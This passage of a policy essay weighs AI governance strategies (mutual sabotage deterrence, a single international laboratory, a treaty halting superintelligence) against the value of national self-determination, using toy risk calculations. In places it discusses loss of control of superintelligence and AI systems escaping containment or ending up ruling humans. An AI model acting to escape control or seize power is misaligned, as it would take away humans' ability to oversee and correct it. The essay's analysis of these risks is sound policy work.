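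Their language is better evidence. They describe a strategic monopoly as leaving rivals subject to the winner's will, which is close to Pettit's definition of domination. Hendrycks and Khoja go further in their reply to RAND's *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025), which had described threats of sabotage as "unilateral and coercive". They argue that those words fit a bid for total dominance better, and that sabotaging such a bid is self-defence. Their example is Russia's fear of an American superintelligence, so they evidently think the United States could be the aggressor. Neither Amodei nor Aschenbrenner says anything like this about his own side. The argument suggests that F is above zero for Hendrycks and Khoja. But they also justify sabotage as a way to preserve the nuclear deterrence that prevents mass death, so the passage doesn't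 show how much they would give up for independence alone.

The case for MAIM sounds different when it is addressed to Americans. *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, a TIME op-ed introducing the idea to general readers, describes it as a framework to "maintain strategic advantage, prevent escalation, and restrict the ambitions of rivals". An American who cared only about American power could agree with that description.

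Their warning about an unshakable totalitarian regime shows that they count lasting tyranny as a serious harm, but MAIM would do little to prevent it. A government can watch and control its own people with AI far short of superintelligence, and its rivals would have little reason to risk a war over that. MAIM would also help to shield such a government from foreign pressure. Wildeford and Delaney object in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that MAIM would mean "locking in the current balance of power" and giving up a chance to make the world more liberal and democratic. That is a major drawback for someone whose F is negative because they hope a democratic victory would free people from autocracy.

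### Compton's limit

Hendrycks and colleagues contrast the slogan "Better dead than Red" with Compton's limit of three in a million, and the two imply very different values of A. Suppose that rushing ahead with AI would cut a rival's chance of dominance by 30 percentage points. An official who would accept 10 extra percentage points of loss-of-control risk in return must think that 0.30 × A is at least 0.10, so A is at least a third. By the same calculation, an official who refused any added risk above three in a million for the same cut must think that A is at most 0.00001. The first official's A is more than 33,000 times the second's, though both might describe the rival in the same terms.

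The second calculation treats Compton's limit as a weight, but it may have been a constraint. Someone applying a weight would accept more risk for a larger benefit. With an A of 0.00001, they would accept three in a million to cut a rival's chance of dominance by 30 percentage points, but only one in a million to cut it by 10 points, and ten in a million to escape certain subjection. Someone applying a constraint would stop at three in a million whatever the benefit. Compton gave only one figure, for one bomb test, so we can't tell which it was.

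The test may also have done little to prevent Nazi rule, since Germany had already lost. If it lowered the chance of a Nazi victory by only six in a million, even someone with an A of 0.5 would accept a risk of no more than three in a million.

Compton's remark about Nazi slavery suggests that he treated three in a million as a constraint. He doesn't say how large a chance of ending mankind he means, and it seems unlikely that anyone would arrive at that figure by working out how many times worse extinction is than slavery. Engineers often set safety limits by picking a risk low enough to ignore and refusing to go above it. We can learn almost nothing about A from such a constraint, except that no rival frightened Compton enough to make him break it.

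A government that applied the limit to AI would have to stop building advanced systems, because nobody can show that the risk is anywhere near that low. Hendrycks and colleagues instead want development to continue more slowly and under supervision, and they accept some risk of war to keep it slow. They use the Compton example to argue that a double-digit risk would be reckless, but they must tolerate a much higher risk than he did.

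### Who can make the threat

MAIM protects a state to the extent that the state can threaten others. The United States and China can, and perhaps Russia can too. Delaney thinks Russia might have more reason than China to use sabotage, because Russia can't compete in AI any other way. Hendrycks and Khoja worry that a country in Russia's position might even prefer a preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their models.

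Kenya or Peru could object to an American recursion but couldn't do much to stop it. In Wood's terms, MAIM relies on reciprocal power, and most countries have very little of it. They would still benefit if the great powers prevented each other from racing, because the risk of losing control would fall for everyone. A small country that could choose between several suppliers of AI would also be less dependent than one that relied on a single dominant power. But that protection would be a side effect of a bargain between larger states. If Washington and Beijing agreed to a joint project, or divided the world into spheres of influence, MAIM would give smaller countries no way to oppose it.

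Non-proliferation would affect them more directly, because the states that make advanced chips and frontier models would decide who could have them. Terrorists are the stated target, but tracking every shipment of chips also means deciding which governments can be trusted to receive them.

*The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* (Sytsma, 2026), published by RAND, gives a reason to expect this burden to grow. In its economic model, actors compare the value of an AI capability with the cost of getting it. Once someone has demonstrated a capability, the cost of reproducing it falls as hardware and algorithms improve and knowledge spreads. More and more actors then want it, which widens the gap between demand and the access that the controlling states will tolerate. A country that can't afford a capability today might be able to in a few years, only for another government to block it.

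The formula leaves this out because it sets the loss from a peaceful balance at zero. A citizen of a small country might set it at 0.03, for being at the mercy of several great powers and their export rules. In the comparison between MAIM and a safe monopoly, this would raise the lowest F that supports MAIM from about 0.08 to 0.10. The change is small because 0.03 is small, but people in different countries could reasonably choose very different figures.

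### Red lines that move by inches

A threat can deter a state only if that state knows what would trigger it. Wildeford and Delaney argue that a nuclear attack is unmistakable, whereas AI progress comes in small steps. A state could keep taking these steps indefinitely without any one of them being enough to justify an attack.

*Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay by David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, adds that an intelligence recursion makes a poor red line because it comes so late. Once thousands of AI systems are doing research unaided, a rival may have hardly any time to respond. An earlier line would be hard to draw, because training a model to write better software will probably also make it better at AI research. Developers also often can't predict what a new model will be able to do or how much they can improve it later.

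Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a recursion is clear enough, and that most projections put months to years between its start and superintelligence. They also argue that deterrence doesn't need exact lines. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, without saying how destructive, and no rival has taken down the American power grid with one. Vague laws, such as those that forbid "unreasonable" conduct, also restrain people.

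Hendrycks and Khoja's example fits the power grid better than AI research. Everyone notices a blackout, but the share of research that AI does by itself can rise gradually, month by month. They would deal with this through constant talks and, if those failed, mild sabotage to warn a rival that it had gone too far. That might work if a recursion took years. If it took two months, there might be time for only one or two warnings.

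### What rivals can see

AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), by Jason Ross Arnold, argues that states would find it harder to observe each other's progress than the MAIM paper acknowledges. A state could overlook a dangerous project or attack a harmless one. Wildeford and Delaney note that developers might hide data centres underground or spread the work across many sites. Even if the buildings were visible, foreign analysts might misjudge what the systems inside could do.

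Inspections would help, and Hendrycks and colleagues say that the threat of sabotage gives states the leverage to demand them. Abecassis thinks this is circular. A threat to attack when a rival crosses a line is credible only if the attacker can tell that the rival has crossed it, which already requires inspections. To avoid this problem, a state might have to threaten something it can see, including things unrelated to AI. He likens this to blackmail and expects states to resist it.

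In reply, Hendrycks and Khoja argue that poor visibility is a problem for any race to superintelligence, and that MAIM at least gives states a reason to let inspectors in. They add that security at most laboratories is so lax that a well-resourced state can already learn a lot. The first point is fair, since states wouldn't see any better without MAIM, but mistakes are more dangerous when a government has promised to attack based on what it sees. The second point holds only while laboratories stay insecure, and the strategy's own non-proliferation measures would make them more secure.

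### From sabotage to war

A state that sabotages a nuclear power's most valuable project can't be sure how that power will respond. Wildeford and Delaney cite a 2018 American nuclear policy review that said the United States might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. China's leaders might rather risk American domination than nuclear war, in which case their threat of sabotage would be empty. Rehman and colleagues doubt that even a credible threat would work, because a state that halts its programme loses about as much as one whose programme is destroyed, so it might as well carry on and hope the sabotage fails.

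MIRI's essay argues that sabotage would probably delay a determined rival without stopping it. Abecassis has taken part in exercises in which players act out a superintelligence race, and the American and Chinese teams commonly sabotaged each other's projects. He hadn't seen a game in which sabotage halted AI development, though he admits the sample is small. If delay isn't enough to deter a state that thinks its survival is at stake, the other side would have to threaten wider punishment, which is more likely to lead to war.

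Hendrycks and Khoja respond that MAIM can be useful even when it doesn't stop a rival. It discourages the riskiest methods and so pushes developers towards safer ones. A state that insists on racing must also spend heavily on defences, which slows it down and reveals its intentions. If it goes on fortifying its projects and refuses to negotiate, others could "justifiably consider sober next steps", which might mean war. Hendrycks and Khoja don't think it would come to that, because they doubt any state would race at all costs against so strong a response.

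Whether MAIM would work depends on how governments weigh domination against war. The threatened state has to fear domination enough to risk a war. With ω at 1, China would need an A of at least 0.30 to accept a 15-point increase in the risk of war in exchange for a 50-point cut in the chance of American dominance. If its A were 0.10, it wouldn't carry out the threat. The United States would have to care more about avoiding war than about winning.

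Delaney estimates the probability of each step. He gives about a 70% chance that China will expect an American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless. If it does, he gives a 60% chance that China will do enough damage to delay American AI by at least six months, and, if that happens, a 60% chance that the United States will back down. Multiplying these gives about a 25% chance that all three happen. These are one researcher's guesses, and he notes that the steps affect one another, since China is less likely to act if it expects the United States to hit back hard. He thinks MAIM is more likely to fail than to work.

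### How much like the bomb

Wildeford and Delaney list seven features that made nuclear deterrence work, and find most of them missing or doubtful in MAIM. Besides having clear lines and good visibility, a nuclear power knows who has attacked it, is confident that its own weapons will survive, and knows that they will do terrible damage. A state relying on MAIM might not know who was behind an attack or whether its own sabotage would succeed. The danger of losing control is also different, because a nuclear weapon can't decide to launch itself.

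Hendrycks and Khoja say the comparison with MAD was only meant as a teaching aid. Nuclear deterrence relies on the threat of punishment after an attack, whereas MAIM relies on stopping a project before it succeeds. MAIM therefore doesn't need weapons that can survive a first strike. The victim also doesn't need to know who sabotaged it, because the prospect of sabotage is a deterrent no matter who is responsible. They add that MAD has lasted even though its assumptions have often been under strain.

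Hendrycks and Khoja want early sabotage to signal to a rival that it has gone too far. But if the rival doesn't know who carried out the sabotage, it doesn't know whom to negotiate with or what would satisfy them. They prefer the example of the American effort to stop Iran's nuclear programme to that of mutual assured destruction. The Iranian case shows that states do attack dangerous projects in advance. However, Iran had no nuclear weapons and couldn't stop an American project in return, so the case better illustrates what a great power can do to a smaller one than how two great powers restrain each other.

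### Whose war risk is it?

Many of these objections concern the risk of war, and Hendrycks and Khoja think the critics are blaming MAIM for dangers that come from the race itself. Rivals would have reason to attack a superintelligence project even if nobody had proposed MAIM.

In his review, Delaney compares three futures, which can help show how much this matters. In the first, sabotage escalates into a nuclear war. In the second, the United States and China slow down together, and the result depends on whether researchers use the extra time to align AI and how good a future shared with China would be. In the third, China doesn't interfere and the United States races ahead, and the result depends on the chance of aligning AI in a hurry and how good a future dominated by the United States would be.

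Suppose a hurried American project has a 0.30 chance of ending in loss of control, and a slow joint project has a 0.10 chance. If AI stays under control, the first leads to American dominance and the second to a shared future. Assuming a nuclear war would be as bad as losing control, the table shows the lowest F at which MAIM is better. All the figures are invented.

| Chance that MAIM leads to nuclear war | Lowest F if a shared future has no loss | Lowest F if a shared future has a loss of 0.10 |
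|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | −0.16 | −0.04 |
| 0.20 | −0.03 | 0.07 |
| 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.19 |
| 0.40 | 0.23 | 0.31 |

When the chance of war is low, even someone who would quite like American dominance should choose MAIM, because it makes AI safer. If the chance of war is 0.30, MAIM makes sense only for someone who thinks American dominance is at least a tenth as bad as catastrophe. That threshold rises to nearly a fifth for someone who also dislikes sharing the future with China's government. Anyone who accepts the critics' view of the war risk and still firmly supports MAIM must therefore assign a substantial value to F.

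The table assumes that the American race carries no risk of war. If it carried the same 0.30 chance as MAIM, the lowest F in the third row would fall from 0.10 to −0.29, and almost everyone should prefer MAIM. The comparison therefore depends heavily on how much of the war risk MAIM adds. Remote data centres and regular talks would probably reduce the risk, but leaving projects exposed and teaching governments to regard sabotage as legitimate might increase it. Hendrycks and Khoja are right that a race without MAIM wouldn't be peaceful, but they don't show that their measures would make war less likely overall.

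### Resilience, and earlier red lines

RAND researchers have since looked for stability without threats of preventive attack. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes making the American AI industry more resilient, so that an attack would achieve less and be less tempting. It draws on developments that stabilised the Cold War, presumably including missiles that could survive a first strike. Hendrycks and Khoja would worry about this step, since they treat heavy fortification as a sign that a state intends to break out.

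The disagreement is partly about how much power superintelligence would give its owner. If a country could withstand a rival's breakthrough and catch up, as the strategy's name suggests, coming second would be bearable and nobody would need to attack. But if the first state to succeed could overpower everyone else, a resilient American industry would be what China feared. Resilience also wouldn't prevent loss of control, so someone who shared Hendrycks and colleagues' view of a fast recursion would want more than resilience.

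In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr proposes adding mutual restraint and assurances to resilience. States would then limit themselves by agreement, which involves less domination than a rival imposing limits by threatening their data centres. Agreement would be hard to reach, however. A RAND mathematical model of the race, which weighs the gains from being first against dangers including war and loss of control, suggests that incentives will continue to favour acceleration. Hendrycks and Khoja would argue that restraint therefore needs to be backed by a threat.

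Abecassis accepts that states will act to stop a rival from building superintelligence, but he would draw the red line much earlier. Chip factories and large concentrations of computing power are easier to monitor than a research project's progress, and stopping a rival at that stage leaves more room for error. However, everyone would wait longer for some of AI's benefits, and the great powers would give up the slow joint development that MAIM is supposed to allow. He also co-wrote *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* with Scher and other colleagues, which proposes halting dangerous development by treaty.

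## Halting development or placing it under joint control

Under MAIM, each great power judges for itself when a rival has gone too far. A treaty could set one limit for everyone in advance, and several authors would use one to take the most dangerous AI projects out of national control. Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, would let a single international laboratory continue this work, while *A Narrow Path* and Scher and colleagues would have everyone stop. Under either plan, no country would win the AI race, and rivals wouldn't have to rely on threatening each other. But some country might refuse to take part, and someone would need the power to stop it.

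### One laboratory for the world

The consortium would be the only body allowed to train AI above a computing limit, which Hausenloy and colleagues suggest setting at 10<sup>24</sup> arithmetic operations. Member governments would order cloud companies to block larger training runs and would check that other members were doing the same. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) presents the ban as a draft treaty that draws on the agreements on nuclear and chemical weapons.

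The laboratory's scientists would start with models about as capable as GPT-4, try to prove them safe, and only then build stronger ones. If they couldn't prove a model safe, they would stop and wait for a breakthrough. They would work on an isolated network, undergo background checks, and sign secrecy agreements backed by the threat of prison. The laboratory might be in Singapore, which has good relations with both the United States and China.

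Hausenloy and colleagues want an early promise that every country can join the consortium. Members would share in the scientific and economic benefits, while countries that stayed out or broke the rules would face export controls on AI chips, chip designs and chipmaking equipment. The proposal recommends that many countries join the ban but few take part in the research, and the laboratory would vet its results before sharing them, even with members. *Taking control* (2023), a companion paper, claims that the consortium would give the world "democratic oversight". But the proposal contains no voting rule, so a country such as Peru could join and receive new medicines without having any say in what the laboratory built next.

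The missing rule matters because the laboratory might build a superintelligence that it could control. Whoever appointed the laboratory's directors would then hold a decisive lead. If the US and Chinese governments appointed them, the world would be unipolar, with those two governments jointly holding power over everyone else.

### Nobody builds

A Narrow Path sets out a plan in three phases. In the first, countries adopt laws meant to keep anyone from developing superintelligence for twenty years. The laws would ban AI systems that improve other AI systems or can escape the environments that contain them, and would require a licence for models above a certain size. National regulators would enforce the laws, supported by a treaty. In the second phase, international institutions would keep rivalry between states, or a rogue project, from wrecking the arrangement. The third phase is for developing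 the science needed to control far more powerful AI. The paper calls for a response that is "coordinated rather than unilaterally imposed" and mentions the dangers of imposing one, so its concerns evidently include who holds power as well as extinction.

Scher and colleagues have drafted a much more detailed agreement, with fifteen articles and a commentary on each. It would last until AI development could go ahead safely, which they think might take decades. It would ban training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> operations, a little less than the Chinese company DeepSeek used for a model that was near the state of the art in August 2025. Runs between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> operations would require an American and a Chinese inspector to be on site and give written approval. Smaller runs would need no permission. People could keep using existing models, and developers could still make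 specialised AI for tasks such as diagnosing disease.

A limit on computing wouldn't work for long by itself, because better algorithms cut the computing needed to reach a given level of ability to about a third each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10<sup>24</sup> operations to train today would take only 10<sup>22</sup> in a little over four years, and anyone could train it without permission. The draft therefore restricts research into better training methods and better AI chips. Officials would interview researchers, keep track of where they worked and place auditors in some organisations. Scher and colleagues admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but they see no other way to make a halt last.

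The United States and China would govern the agreement through a council that initially had no other members. They would have to agree on every decision, and either could veto changes proposed by the technical staff. Other countries could suggest amendments, but the council could ignore their suggestions. Any amendment it adopted would bind those countries even though they had no vote on it.

An earlier draft, *Article III*, appeared on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book about the dangers of superintelligence. It gave every country one vote in a conference that set policy and elected ten of the council's fifteen members. The permanent members of the UN Security Council held the other five seats, but they had no veto, and a simple majority could order an inspection. Scher and colleagues defend the narrower council, arguing that no agreement could work without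 the United States and China and that fewer governments can change the rules faster. They may be right, but most countries would lose the share of control that the earlier draft gave them.

### Refusing and leaving

Under the 2025 agreement, a country that refuses to join may own or operate chips that could contribute to superintelligence only under supervision. If there is credible evidence that it is trying to build superintelligence, members can impose sanctions, sabotage the project, seize its chips or, as a last resort, bomb its data centres. A member that wants to leave must give a year's notice and surrender or disable its large chip clusters and advanced chip-making equipment before it goes, and it can still face the same measures afterwards.

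Whether this is domination depends on how arbitrary power is defined. If known and effective rules are enough to keep power from being arbitrary, the draft does fairly well. An attacker must publish its reasons and the conditions for stopping, and may not use the attack to annex territory or change a government. But the council that reviews each attack can make decisions only when both members agree, so the United States or China could presumably block a finding against itself. If people must share control of the power they live under, the draft would leave nearly everyone outside those two countries dominated.

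On Pettit's account, a country can't complain merely because others stop it from endangering everyone. It has a stronger complaint if they also decide what is dangerous without consulting it. Under the draft, members must assume that any unauthorised training above the limits is aimed at superintelligence. The draft's penalties also extend beyond the dangerous act, because a country that objected only to the two-member council would lose the large chip clusters it used for harmless services.

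The earlier draft would answer much of this complaint. A country that lost a vote would be like a citizen who lost an election, subject to a power that it had helped to control and might redirect next time. The comparison works less well for people under a dictatorship, since their ruler's vote gives them no control. Countries that never joined would have no vote, although they could get one by joining.

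The council's power would also be narrower than that of the winner of a race to superintelligence. It could take away a country's chips, but without a superintelligence it could not disarm every army on Earth. The United States and China can already coerce most countries in many ways. The draft would add to that power by making some attacks lawful and requiring other members not to retaliate against attacks that follow the rules.

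### Between anarchy and hierarchy

In *Bounding Superpowers* (2024), Daniel Deudney, a political scientist at Johns Hopkins University, and Devanshu Singh argue that anarchy and hierarchy are both dangerous, and that mutual restraint can avoid the dangers of each. In an anarchy, nobody has the authority to stop a state from building something that could kill everyone. In a hierarchy, the state at the top can stop the others, but nobody can stop it. Under mutual restraint, all states, including the strongest, accept limits that the others can enforce. The American constitution is an example, since the states gave up the right to make war on one another without handing it to any one state.

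Rendall and colleagues, who cite the essay, add that if a superintelligence escaped human control, it might itself end up at the top of the hierarchy. A state that raced for supremacy to escape anarchy could therefore create a ruler that no constitution would restrain.

By this standard, the 2025 agreement is half successful. Washington and Beijing would restrain each other, down to approving individual training runs, but the rest of the world would face a hierarchy with both of them at the top. If either broke the agreement, the other could respond with sabotage, so enforcement between them would ultimately rely on much the same threat as MAIM. The earlier draft comes closer to mutual restraint for everyone.

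A shared laboratory needs stronger restraints than a halt does. It would gather the best researchers, the largest computers and eventually the most powerful AI in one place, so a small group that seized it might gain power over the world. A group that took over the council during a halt would get inspectors and many chips. That could be a dangerous head start, but the group would still have to build the superintelligence.

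### The price of a halt

Scher and colleagues are unusually open about their plan's drawbacks. They list the loss of useful AI, a risk of authoritarian abuse, the end of America's technological lead, leaks of sensitive information during inspections, and losses to industry and financial markets. They accept these drawbacks because they think a race to superintelligence would be more dangerous.

Let J be an added term for the loss from living under a joint halt, including both the council's power and delayed benefits. Suppose that without a halt, either humans lose control or a peaceful balance follows. With a halt, a secret project might still lead to loss of control, or an attack on a country that refused might start a great-power war. Otherwise, people live under the halt. The table shows the highest J at which the halt is still the better choice, with ω set to 1 and invented probabilities.

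| Loss of control without a halt | Loss of control with a halt | War caused by enforcing the halt | J is at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.02 | 0 | 0.08 |
| 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.22 |
| 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.53 |

Scher and colleagues think that developers are not on track to align superintelligence before they build it, so they could recommend a halt even if they regarded it as a very heavy loss, as in the bottom row. We can infer more about how bad they consider a halt from their claim that a 10% chance of human extinction should be enough to justify a global one. On the figures in the second row, someone who agreed with that claim would have to think that decades under the council, without more advanced AI, were no worse than a 3% chance of catastrophe.

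The table understates the case for a halt, because it assumes that a race leads to a peaceful balance whenever humans stay in control. Scher and colleagues warn that on the current path, one to ten people might control superintelligence. If the race in the second row also had a 0.40 chance of such an outcome, with a loss of 0.20, the ceiling on J would rise from 0.03 to 0.12. So a person who hates domination could support a halt partly for that reason, as long as they expected the council's power to be milder than a winner's.

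Like Compton, Scher and colleagues sometimes seem to apply a constraint. They call a 10% risk unacceptable and note that the nuclear industry takes strict precautions against dangers hundreds of times less likely. But they also advise world leaders to weigh the risks and benefits of pauses of different lengths, and they allow that leaders may one day have to compare the danger of a rival's secret project with the danger of abandoning the agreement and building superintelligence themselves. A strict constraint would rule out that comparison, so it is more accurate to say that they give very heavy weight to avoiding loss of control.

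They also give a clue about ω. A footnote describes a single superintelligence built outside the agreement as comparable in danger to "a mass thermonuclear exchange". If the two are equally bad, bombing a data centre at a 5% risk of nuclear war makes sense only if it lowers the chance of losing control by more than five percentage points. Russia could make that risk very high, but a small country without nuclear weapons could not, so it would be more exposed to the council's power even though the same rules applied to both.

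Slowing AI development might have fewer drawbacks than halting it. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports a July proposal for a "verified slowdown" agreed between the United States and China, in which several companies in different countries would approach superintelligence over perhaps a decade. People would get more of AI's benefits sooner, and no single laboratory would have a monopoly. But inspections would be harder, because inspectors would have to tell permitted progress from progress that was too fast.

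### Catching a cheat

Aschenbrenner thinks a government could break out of any AI treaty too easily, and Hendrycks and colleagues also doubt that anyone could verify or enforce a moratorium. Rendall and colleagues favour cooperation but concede that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles and that tests of its capabilities are imprecise.

Scher and colleagues would have inspectors count chips instead. Frontier AI needs thousands of specialised chips, and only a few companies can make them. Within 120 days, members would have to move every cluster more powerful than sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips to a site that inspectors could visit. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. They take about a week to perform 10<sup>22</sup> operations, so the largest legal cluster outside those sites would need about two years for a run of 10<sup>24</sup>.

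A government could cheat on a small scale by linking about 370 hidden H100s, which would cost roughly $12 million and could finish the same run in a month. But with 2025 algorithms, it would only get a kind of model that many people already had. To move far ahead, it would need many more chips, the electricity to run them, and a large staff who kept quiet. The draft offers asylum to people who report violations and cancels any contract that forbids them to speak.

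The United States and China, where inspections matter most, could each refuse a surprise inspection on their own soil, because the whole council must agree to one. The other country would then have to rely on satellites and spies. Scher and colleagues think its intelligence services would probably notice a large secret project, but they admit that a few researchers with ordinary computers might work unnoticed on a different approach to AI.

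The draft may also be out of date. It allows people to keep running existing models because, in August 2025, those models didn't seem able to contribute much to creating superintelligence. Amodei wrote in September 2026 that AI was increasingly helping to build its successors. If so, the draft leaves a large loophole, and closing it would require inspectors to check what the permitted models were doing, which Scher and colleagues warned might become very difficult or even impossible.

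*Treaty-Following AI* proposes agents that obey their owners except when an instruction would breach a chosen treaty. This could discourage officials from using AI to find loopholes. But other countries would still need to know that nobody had removed the restriction, and Scher and colleagues argue that no one can reliably predict how today's models will behave in unfamiliar situations.

Some critics expect countries outside the agreement to overtake those inside it. Scher and colleagues estimate that an American pause would gain only about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and that a pause by both countries would gain perhaps a couple of years before someone else did. The MIRI Technical Governance Team replies that a coalition could hold back non-members if it controlled advanced chips, the factories that make them and access to cloud computing. This works against a small holdout,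 but a coalition without China would have much less control over chips and would face a nuclear power.

An agreement can be worth having even if it might collapse. Suppose an unrestrained race has a 0.30 chance of ending in loss of control, while an agreement has a 0.25 chance of collapsing and a 0.02 chance of ending in loss of control if it holds. Even if every collapse led to loss of control, the total risk under the agreement would be 0.265, slightly lower than the race's. Someone who thought a secure American lead would cut the risk to 0.10, as in the earlier example, would need a much more reliable agreement, unless they also wanted to avoid American dominance.

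### Talking and agreeing

In September 2026, the United States and China announced a dialogue on AI. Scher and colleagues recommend starting with modest steps, because arms control has usually developed in stages. The steps they propose taking immediately include setting up hotlines between the two governments, agreeing on standards for preventing openly released models from helping people make biological weapons, and exchanging information about where large data centres are. The dialogue could help with any of these.

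A dialogue between two governments is only weak evidence that either would give up a training run, because rivals who intended to keep racing would also want to prevent an accident or a misunderstanding from starting a war. In an invented example, an observer thinks there is a 10% chance that both governments would accept a binding limit. The observer also thinks they would be 90% likely to hold talks if they would accept one, and 60% likely otherwise. The announcement of talks should then raise the observer's estimate only to about 14%.

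Admitting foreign inspectors to their largest data centres would be much stronger evidence, because governments that planned to race would have good reason to refuse. If willing governments would admit inspectors with probability 0.5 and unwilling ones with probability 0.02, the same observer's belief that the governments are willing should rise from 10% to about 74%. A binding limit would also need a number that both sides accepted, a way to check it and a penalty for exceeding it, and announcing a dialogue supplies none of these. At the start of December, Lifland and Amodei still disagreed about whether to pause at all.

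Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* credits the Pugwash conferences, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War discussed nuclear weapons, with helping to bring about the Partial Test Ban Treaty and several later agreements. Chinese and Western scientists now hold similar meetings about AI. But the first Pugwash conference was in 1957, six years before the test ban, and many people who work on AI don't expect to have that long. Successful talks are also easier to remember than those that produced no agreement.

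Tomas Lamanauskas, deputy head of the UN's telecommunications agency, thinks binding global rules are essentially unachievable in the current political climate, according to Tech Policy Press' *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI*. Scher and colleagues agree that governments don't yet have the will to adopt their plan. They hope this will change once leaders understand the danger, perhaps after a serious accident.

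Other countries take no part in talks between the United States and China. Any limit those talks produced would probably resemble the two-member council more than the earlier draft that gave every country a vote, because the two governments would have settled the main terms before anyone else could object.

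## Whether shared benefits make up for lost self-determination

Countries excluded from talks between Washington and Beijing might still benefit from AI. Amodei and Aschenbrenner both want the winner to share medicine, economic growth and other peaceful benefits with countries that accept its terms. For many readers, that offer makes the idea of a winner bearable. Whether the offer should reassure them depends on what the winner would hand over.

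### What an offer can contain

A benefit improves people's lives, as a malaria vaccine or a cheap AI tutor would. A guarantee is a promise about how the winner will behave, such as not attacking. A share in control is a vote, a veto or some other way to change what the winner does. A place can have some of these without the others. Puerto Rico, for example, receives federal money and American military protection but has no voting member of Congress.

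| Strategy | Benefits | Guarantees | Share in control | Who could take the offer back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei | Yes, for countries that support the coalition | None spelled out | None spelled out | The coalition |
| Aschenbrenner | Yes, from peaceful uses | Non-interference, for countries that accept the terms | Perhaps a veto for close allies | The United States |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Not part of the deterrent | Protection from a monopoly, through threats of sabotage | Only for states able to carry out sabotage | The great powers, by making a deal with one another |
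| Hausenloy and colleagues | Yes, for members | Every country may join | No voting rule | Whoever runs the laboratory |
| Scher and colleagues | Continued use of existing AI | Limits on how members may attack | The United States and China only | The United States and China, acting together |

Ukraine's experience shows how little a guarantee can be worth. In 1994 Ukraine agreed to give up the Soviet nuclear weapons on its territory, and Russia, Britain and the United States promised to respect its borders. Russia seized Crimea twenty years later and invaded the rest of the country in 2022. Britain and the United States could at least send Ukraine weapons, but if a state with a decisive lead broke its promise, nobody would be strong enough to help the victim.

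### A better life under the same power

The republican argument against relying on benefits has four steps.

1. The winner decides who receives the benefits, on what terms and for how long.
2. The recipients come to rely on them. A country whose hospitals and power grid run on the winner's AI would suffer badly if the winner switched it off.
3. The winner can therefore punish that country whenever it likes, even if it never does.
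4. That power is domination in Pettit's sense, and benefits leave it in place and may add to it.

People could therefore live longer and richer lives under the winner without becoming any freer. If Pettit's kind master hired an excellent doctor for his slave, the slave's health would improve but he would remain under his master's power.

The second step doesn't hold for every gift. Once the winner has published the recipe for a vaccine, any country with a suitable factory can keep making it, whereas an AI service that runs in the winner's data centres can stop overnight. Recipes, factories and downloadable models would therefore leave a country less dependent than a subscription worth the same amount, but they wouldn't reduce the winner's military superiority.

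The argument shows that benefits compensate for domination but don't end it. Compensation can still be worth having, so it doesn't follow that a country should refuse. In the formula, F is then the loss from living under the coalition's power, minus whatever the coalition adds to people's lives beyond what they would have had in a peaceful balance.

Suppose an outsider puts the loss from domination at 0.15 and the value of AI's benefits at 0.10. If those benefits would come only from a winning coalition and were sure to last, F would be 0.05. If half of them would have arrived anyway, F would be 0.10. If there was also an even chance that the coalition would withhold the other half, F would be about 0.125, before counting any harm to a country that had come to rely on those benefits. An outsider whose beliefs about risk imply a ceiling of 0.10 on F would welcome the coalition's victory in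 the first case and oppose it in the last.

### What defenders of the offer could reply

Domination comes in degrees, so a defender could say that a generous and law-abiding winner would dominate other countries only slightly. But the defender has to identify something other than the winner's good character that would limit its power. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) distinguishes dependence from subordination. It argues that countries such as Japan and South Korea can't avoid relying on American or Chinese AI, but can keep enough capacity, choice and bargaining power that no single supplier controls them. Even that is difficult. Noetra, a Japanese project to build AI for robots, plans to use about 27,500 Nvidia chips, so the American government would still have leverage over it. A country with a decisive lead in AI would have far more power over others than that.

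A defender could also say that weak states already live at the mercy of nuclear powers. Peru couldn't stop an American or Russian nuclear attack today, and few Peruvians worry about it. This reply works only if a decisive lead would add little to the power that strong states already have. But nuclear weapons are a clumsy way to interfere. No government would threaten to destroy Lima over a mining tax, but a state that ran Peru's payment systems could threaten to disrupt them. Nuclear powers also hold each other in check, so a small country that falls out with one can turn to another. If an outsider puts the loss from today's great powers at 0.03 and the loss from a single winner at 0.15, the reply accounts for only 0.03 of the winner's 0.15 and leaves 0.12 unanswered. The reply is even weaker for France and India, which have their own nuclear deterrents to lose.

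I find the appeal to lives saved harder to dismiss.

Nearly five million children under five die every year. If a winner's AI prevented most of those deaths, it would be hard to tell the parents that their country's independence mattered more. But this argument works only if the gain depends on somebody winning. Amodei thinks AI will improve health more or less by default, so on his view many of the new treatments would come without a winner. The winner would also have to deliver the treatments. Existing medicine could already prevent or treat most of the causes of those children's deaths, and rich countries haven't made sure that it does.

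A people might reasonably accept less independence in return for longer lives, just as a person might take a job with a domineering boss to pay for a child's treatment. It is much less clear that those who would gain power over them have the right to make that choice for them.

### What Atoms for Peace delivered

Amodei and Aschenbrenner both look to nuclear history for a model. In December 1953, President Eisenhower proposed that governments give uranium to an international agency for use in medicine, farming and electricity generation. The International Atomic Energy Agency opened in 1957, but it never became the large uranium bank he had described. The United States mostly made separate agreements with dozens of countries, and it supplied many of them with research reactors and fuel.

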